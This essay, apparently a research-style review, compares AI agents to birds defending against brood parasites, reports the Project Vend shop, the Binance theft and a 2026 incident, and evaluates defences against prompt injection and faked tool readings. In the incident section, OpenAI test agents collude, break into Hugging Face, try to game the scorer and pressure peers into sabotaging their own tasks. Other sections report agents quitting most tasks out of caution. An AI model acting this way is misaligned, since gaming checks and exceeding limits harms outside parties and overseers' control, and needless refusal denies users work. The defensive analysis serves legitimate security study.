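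*Project Vend: Phase two* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, which was one of the most effective changes. Quotes became higher and waiting times longer, but both were more realistic. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared.

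Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which lost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount lost only part of it. Both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor safeguard, as exact copies of a protein were in Salathé and Soyer's simulated hosts.

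As employees grew tired of asking for discounts, some tried other tricks:

- During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had chosen a particular name. Claudius believed this, then confused naming the manager with appointing one and announced that a member of staff was the new CEO. Anthropic had to step in. The trick began with a false belief about a vote and ended by changing who Claudius thought was in charge.
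- An employee reported seeing people take items without paying. Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The report may have been true, but Claudius acted on it without checking.
- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Nobody had to lie to them, because neither agent had considered the law.

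Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, and the reporters also found ways to get free goods. The improvements had helped Claudius deal with honest customers much more than with dishonest ones.

Agents can also lose money to a better negotiator without any deception. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* describes a later test in which agents traded employees' belongings. In the runs that mixed two Claude models, the stronger one got better deals. Both models were presumably trying to do the same thing, so this is evidence about ability.

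### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of its own AI tools. This is a field case, though the tool was only part of the attack.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the attack on Binance began in June, when an employee who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. They offered another engineer a sham job interview whose assignment contained malicious code. On 20 October, they used Binance's internal AI tool to help reach two more engineers' computers.

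Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the hack. He says the rest, including a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, was familiar, and "none of it required a model." Segal has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his account fits the sequence of events Binance published.

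The attackers were working from an engineer's compromised computer, so their requests to the tool presumably appeared to come from someone entitled to make them. If so, they exploited the engineer's authority. Similarly, a thief who steals a landlord's key can change the setting on a thermostat that works perfectly, and replacing it with a maximizer that obeyed the same key wouldn't help. The attack is therefore a reason to restrict what an AI tool can do for a single employee, but very weak evidence about whether homeostatic agents are easier to exploit.

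### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents that pursue a score too hard can cause much more harm than the loss of a few metal cubes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a staged evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

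Each agent had to exploit a specified software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. OpenAI had not included a check on how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks. They didn't, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

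The agents had a bounded objective, passing a test, although they behaved like relentless maximizers. They kept going because they believed they had not yet passed, much as a warbler keeps feeding a chick that never stops begging. A limit on effort would have helped, as would a separate need to follow the rules, one the agents wouldn't sacrifice to pass.

The agents formed the false belief about the scorer by reading a paper about the test; no outside adversary planted it. But they also manipulated one another. Some recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its sacrifice could save hundreds of others.

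Agents that cared only about their own scores would have had little reason to join the attack, although some believed they had already failed. METR found that the agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. The same willingness to help that employees exploited to get discounts from Claudius may therefore have helped these agents recruit one another. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

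METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and focused on one week of activity. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they acknowledge that these readers made mistakes and may have described the attackers too charitably. The broad sequence of events is better established than the motives of the agents under investigation.

### Limits of case reports

In the Hugging Face figures, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total, which suggests that such behaviour is rare. But they were 58% of the agents that used the message board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active there when the attack began quickly joined in, which suggests that such behaviour is almost inevitable once agents can talk to one another.

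Most case reports don't give even one such total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents without knowing how many agents were running. Successful tricks also make better stories than failed ones. Employees who talked Claudius into giving them a free tungsten cube would tell their colleagues, while someone who was politely refused might not bother.

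Causes are also hard to separate. Landymore's headline blames the Binance theft on employees who were using AI to write code. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes the interview, while *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) gives the interviews and the AI tool equal weight. The attack may have needed all three. At Anthropic's shop, the model, tools and instructions changed while customers were losing interest in asking for discounts, so we can't tell from the rise in profits how much each change contributed.

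None of these agents fits either type cleanly, which is a more serious problem for the critic's claim. Claudius was told to maximize profit but gave its stock away, and the Hugging Face agents pursued a goal with an upper limit as if it had none. Bansal and colleagues' marketplace could support a better test because its software is public. Researchers could run the same models against the same dishonest sellers twice, telling the shopping agents to find the best offer in one run and to accept the first suitable offer in the other. They would need to check that the instruction changed how the agents shopped, since agents told to find the best offer have tended to take the first one anyway.

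## Host defences that can be built into AI agents

Suppose a shop uses an agent to keep its shelves stocked. Each week, the agent reads a stock sensor and buys whatever is missing, up to 100 units at 10 coins each. The supplier learns to fake the reading so the shelves always look empty. The agent then spends 1,000 coins a week, or 52,000 a year, on goods nobody needs. Limiting the agent's effort, here to 100 units a week, caps the weekly loss, but the total keeps growing for as long as the supplier fakes the reading.

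False readings also mislead language models. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the output of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables unchanged. For example, they attached the highest revenue to the wrong store. Agents built on a GPT model solved 92–99% of 118 tasks with accurate output, depending on the software around the model, and 59–67% with altered output.

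Most host defences, including the four kinds Del Giudice describes for nervous systems, have a counterpart that could help the shop.

### Random checks

The shop could send someone to count the stock at random times. If this gives a 20% chance each week of exposing the fraud, and exposure ends it, the fraud lasts 1/0.2 = 5 weeks on average. The expected loss falls from 52,000 coins to 5,000.

Counting takes time. If each count costs 100 coins and the shop counts in a fifth of all weeks, it spends 1,040 coins a year. Counting saves 47,000 coins when the shop meets a dishonest supplier, so it pays if the chance of meeting one in a given year is above about 2%. A bird deciding whether to reject odd eggs faces the same kind of threshold.

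A penalty could deter the supplier from cheating. In the model in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a false claim is profitable only if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of an audit. The supplier gains at most 1,000 coins a week, so a penalty of 5,000 is enough when the chance is 20%. The penalty must be much larger if audits often miss cheating. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes spot checks on companies that run AI models for other people, and considers a case where an audit catches one false step only 3 times in 161. The penalty would have to be 54 times the gain from cheating if every job were audited, and 537 times if one in ten were. A supplier may also avoid the penalty by disappearing and returning under a new name.

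Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested random audits on two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The experiment gives little evidence that the audits deterred violations. When the risk manager audited 30% of proposals, 0.6% of approved deals broke the rules if each audit checked one of the trader's four claims, and 1.0% did if it checked all four. The rate was below 1% even without any audits, and the one-claim audits never caught a violation. Auditing every proposal instead of none reduced the agents' joint payoff on borderline deals by about 6%.

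A clever adversary will also adjust its lies to the checks. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) analyses a team of robots that map an area together while an attacker controls one of them. The others can re-measure what it reports, but this uses up their budget. The attacker does the most damage without being detected by telling a few enormous lies if the others rarely check, or small lies that pass for measurement error if they check often. A supplier facing frequent counts could add five units to each order, which would look like ordinary breakage and bring in 2,600 coins a year.

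Language models controlled the honest robots in Anand and Pappas's experiments. The models showed no bias in which reports they re-checked, but the number of checks was unpredictable. The shop should therefore use a simple program to schedule its counts instead of letting the agent schedule them.

### Independent cues

The shop could also install a second sensor that calculates the stock from sales at the till, and let the agent order only when both sensors show a shortage. If the supplier has a one-in-ten chance of also faking the till data, the expected loss is a tenth of 52,000 coins, or 5,200. But if both sensors send their readings through the same online account, a supplier who steals its password can fake both, so the second sensor adds no protection.

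| Defence | Expected yearly loss to a dishonest supplier (coins) |
|---|---|
| None | 52,000 |
| Random counts | 5,000 |
| Second sensor on a separate account | 5,200 |
| Second sensor on a separate account, with random counts | 500 |
| Second sensor on the same account | 52,000 |
| Second sensor on the same account, with random counts | 5,000 |

These figures are for a supplier that gets only one try at the second sensor. If it could try again every week, it would eventually succeed, and the expected loss without stock counts would rise from 5,200 coins to about 43,000. The agent should therefore call for a stock count when the sensors disagree, and not just cancel the order.

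The second sensor also causes mistakes. If each sensor misses a real shortage 2% of the time, an agent that needs both to agree will miss about 4% of shortages. In a shop that restocks weekly, this means about two weeks a year with empty shelves instead of one.

Reading the same sensor twice is a weak defence. Tao and Yin's agents did better on a second attempt if only the first output was false. When later outputs could also be false, the agents often checked their answer and still got it wrong.

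*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measures independence by the smallest number of separate organisations that an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a claim. In a set of 70,966 people, companies and other entities under sanctions, the evidence on about three-quarters appeared to rest on a single authority, and on only 15% did it appear to rest on three or more. The paper also proves that an agent can safely carry on despite k corrupted sources only if it has more than 2k independent ones. The shop's two sensors let it notice a fake reading but not tell which reading is true, so it would need a third sensor to keep ordering safely while one was faked.

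Language models can apply a rule like this when someone tells them to. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes attacks that use safety warnings to make agents reject a tour company or taxi driver. Telling the agents to find independent corroboration before acting on a warning cut the attacks' success rate from 68.4% to 3.6% across 450 answers from three models. An attacker who knew the rule could fake corroboration by posting differently worded warnings from many accounts. The rule also harms honest users, because an agent that follows it will discount a real danger that only one customer has noticed.

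### Individual variation

The nearest AI equivalent of the zitting cisticola's varied eggs is a group of models that tend to fail in different ways.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested this by letting groups of models vote on answers. The most varied groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The improvement was largest on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the varied groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. But they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. These mistakes arose without an attacker, and one who could study the whole group might find something that fools most of it.

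Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so a defence that relies on differences between models may weaken as models improve.

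### Limited access to the signal

Several defences against prompt injection work rather like the blood-brain barrier, by limiting what untrusted text can make an agent do.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested these defences on 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks, with 560 combinations of task and attack. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Restriction | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
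|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's permissions as it works | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks any departure from it | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. This is partly because Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent had to change its plan and follow useful instructions it found along the way. In an older benchmark, where only 6 of 97 tasks required a change of plan, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and still completed many tasks.

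Restocking a shop is closer to the older tasks because the agent only has to read a number and place an order. A fixed program could do this and ignore anything the supplier writes. It would still act on a false number, because this kind of barrier controls which signals can affect the agent but doesn't test whether they are true.

The barrier should also be outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attempts to make models reveal secrets, spread across nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's replies before sending them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

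### Costly override

Another defence is to let outsiders change an agent's usual behaviour only if they provide something hard to obtain. Even a small penalty can matter. A penalty of 0.1 stopped Metoyer's agents from overusing their reset button, although it applied to the agents themselves, whereas this defence has to burden the attacker.

No published test seems to isolate this defence in AI agents. The closest evidence comes from Pandey and colleagues' invoice-payment system, in which the agent pays an account only if the bank confirms that it belongs to the named company and it is on a list approved in advance. Otherwise a person decides. Without the list, a fraudster could get paid by using an account under a matching name, but the complete system made no wrong payments in the tests.

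Asking for confirmation slows an agent down. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their success so much that the researchers told them not to ask. Frequent requests may also go to a careless reviewer, like the lenient manager at Anthropic's shop. The restocking agent could avoid most of these problems by asking only about unusual events, such as a third full order in a row.

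### Desertion

Some reed warblers abandon a cuckoo chick without recognizing that it isn't their own. An AI agent can likewise quit a task that looks wrong without working out who is deceiving it or how.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 risky tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as letting a delivery driver into a house. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-4o's safety score also rose, but its helpfulness fell by 0.31.

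The average loss was small partly because most of the models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. The tasks were also full of traps. In ordinary work, an agent that quit this readily would abandon many harmless jobs.

Bonagiri and colleagues' tests involved ambiguous requests and no attacker. An attacker could exploit an agent's readiness to quit by imitating danger, much as a cuckoo's call may drive a warbler off its eggs. The false warnings in *Voluntary Servitude* work similarly, and a rival supplier could use them to make the shop's agent drop an honest supplier. Quitting is therefore safer if the agent must first corroborate the danger, or if it quits by handing the decision to a person.

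### Defences that evolve

Published defences usually do much worse once attackers adapt to them, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) both report.

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let defences and attacks evolve together. They left the model alone and changed its harness, the software that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. GPT-5 repeatedly rewrote the harness, and the researchers built only on versions that kept at least 80% of the original's successes on useful tasks. GPT-5 then wrote new attacks that beat the best harnesses without disrupting the user's task, and these were added to the attacks used to test later harnesses.

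On Li and colleagues' benchmark, the chosen harness cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 50.4% to 3.0%. When not under attack, the agent completed 28 of 60 tasks, compared with 27 before, so the harness avoided the large drop in completed tasks seen with CaMeL and Tool Filter. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same harness cut the attack success rate from 32.1% to 0.9%, while the number of completed tasks fell from 41 to 39.

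These figures are for the benchmark's standard attacks. Of the 82 attacks that evolved during the search, 15 still worked on the defended Qwen model, even though the search had already used those attacks to improve the harness. New attacks might succeed more often. On a benchmark with a wider range of risks, evolved defences only reduced unsafe responses from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

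Including evolved attacks in the search for defences seemed to help. A search with them found four useful harnesses that kept the success rate of standard attacks below 6%, while an equally long search without them found one. With so few harnesses, the difference could be due to chance.

### How agents differ from hosts

Unlike natural selection, designers can inspect an agent and repair it. Once the shop discovers the fake readings, the agent's developer can fix every copy within days, whereas a population of warblers would need a useful mutation to appear by chance and then many generations for it to spread.

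But identical copies also share every weakness. If 1,000 shops use the same restocking agent, a supplier who learns to fake one sensor can take up to a million coins a week from all of them. Giving each copy different software helps only partly, since 43 of the 82 attacks that Wang and colleagues evolved worked on all four harnesses they tried.

Attackers also adapt much faster than parasites. Cuckoo finches have spent half a century adapting to changes in prinia eggs. Ma and colleagues' automated attacker had six attempts per target, each guided by the results of the last, and a program can make six attempts within hours. A defence that an attacker can test freely may therefore fail before its developer sees a real attack.

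The most important difference for the shop is that anyone can copy a successful attack on software, so it can spread quickly, while cuckoos can increase only as fast as they breed. A shop might skip its stock counts because only 1% of shops meet a dishonest supplier each year, below the 2% threshold. Once other suppliers hear how much the fraud pays, the figure could pass 2% within weeks. The shop should base its defences on how common the fraud would become if it worked, and keep them even if they make the fraud disappear.

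### Whether the agent stays homeostatic

Most of these defences don't require an agent that plans far ahead to protect itself and never decides that it is safe enough, which is what advocates of homeostatic agents wanted to avoid. The restocking agent can treat the time since the last stock count as another regulated quantity, with a new random limit after each count. When that time exceeds the limit, the agent requests a count and then stops. Comparing two sensors, refusing an unapproved account and quitting after three suspicious orders are equally simple. Restricting the agent's tools and making its copies differ don't change its objective.

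Choosing the right settings, such as how often to count the stock, does take foresight. Someone has to predict how the supplier will respond to a given rate, adjust the rate, and then predict the response to the new one. An agent that had to do this itself, and was told to make fraud as unlikely as possible, could keep adding sensors and investigating suppliers. One participant in the LessWrong thread worried about this kind of endless search for protection.

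The shop's owner or the agent's developer can do this planning instead. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a separate process searched for better defences and stopped after a fixed number of attempts. The agent then used the resulting defences without having to think about future attackers. The critic on LessWrong was right that defences need harder optimization as attacks improve, but that optimization can happen outside the agent.

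An agent protected in this way remains exposed until the people who maintain it respond. For the shop, a week's delay costs at most 1,000 coins. That may be acceptable, but it wouldn't be for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that controls large payments or a power station. Such an agent may need to predict attacks for itself, and its designer would then have to set a level of risk at which it stops taking precautions, as faul_sname suggested.
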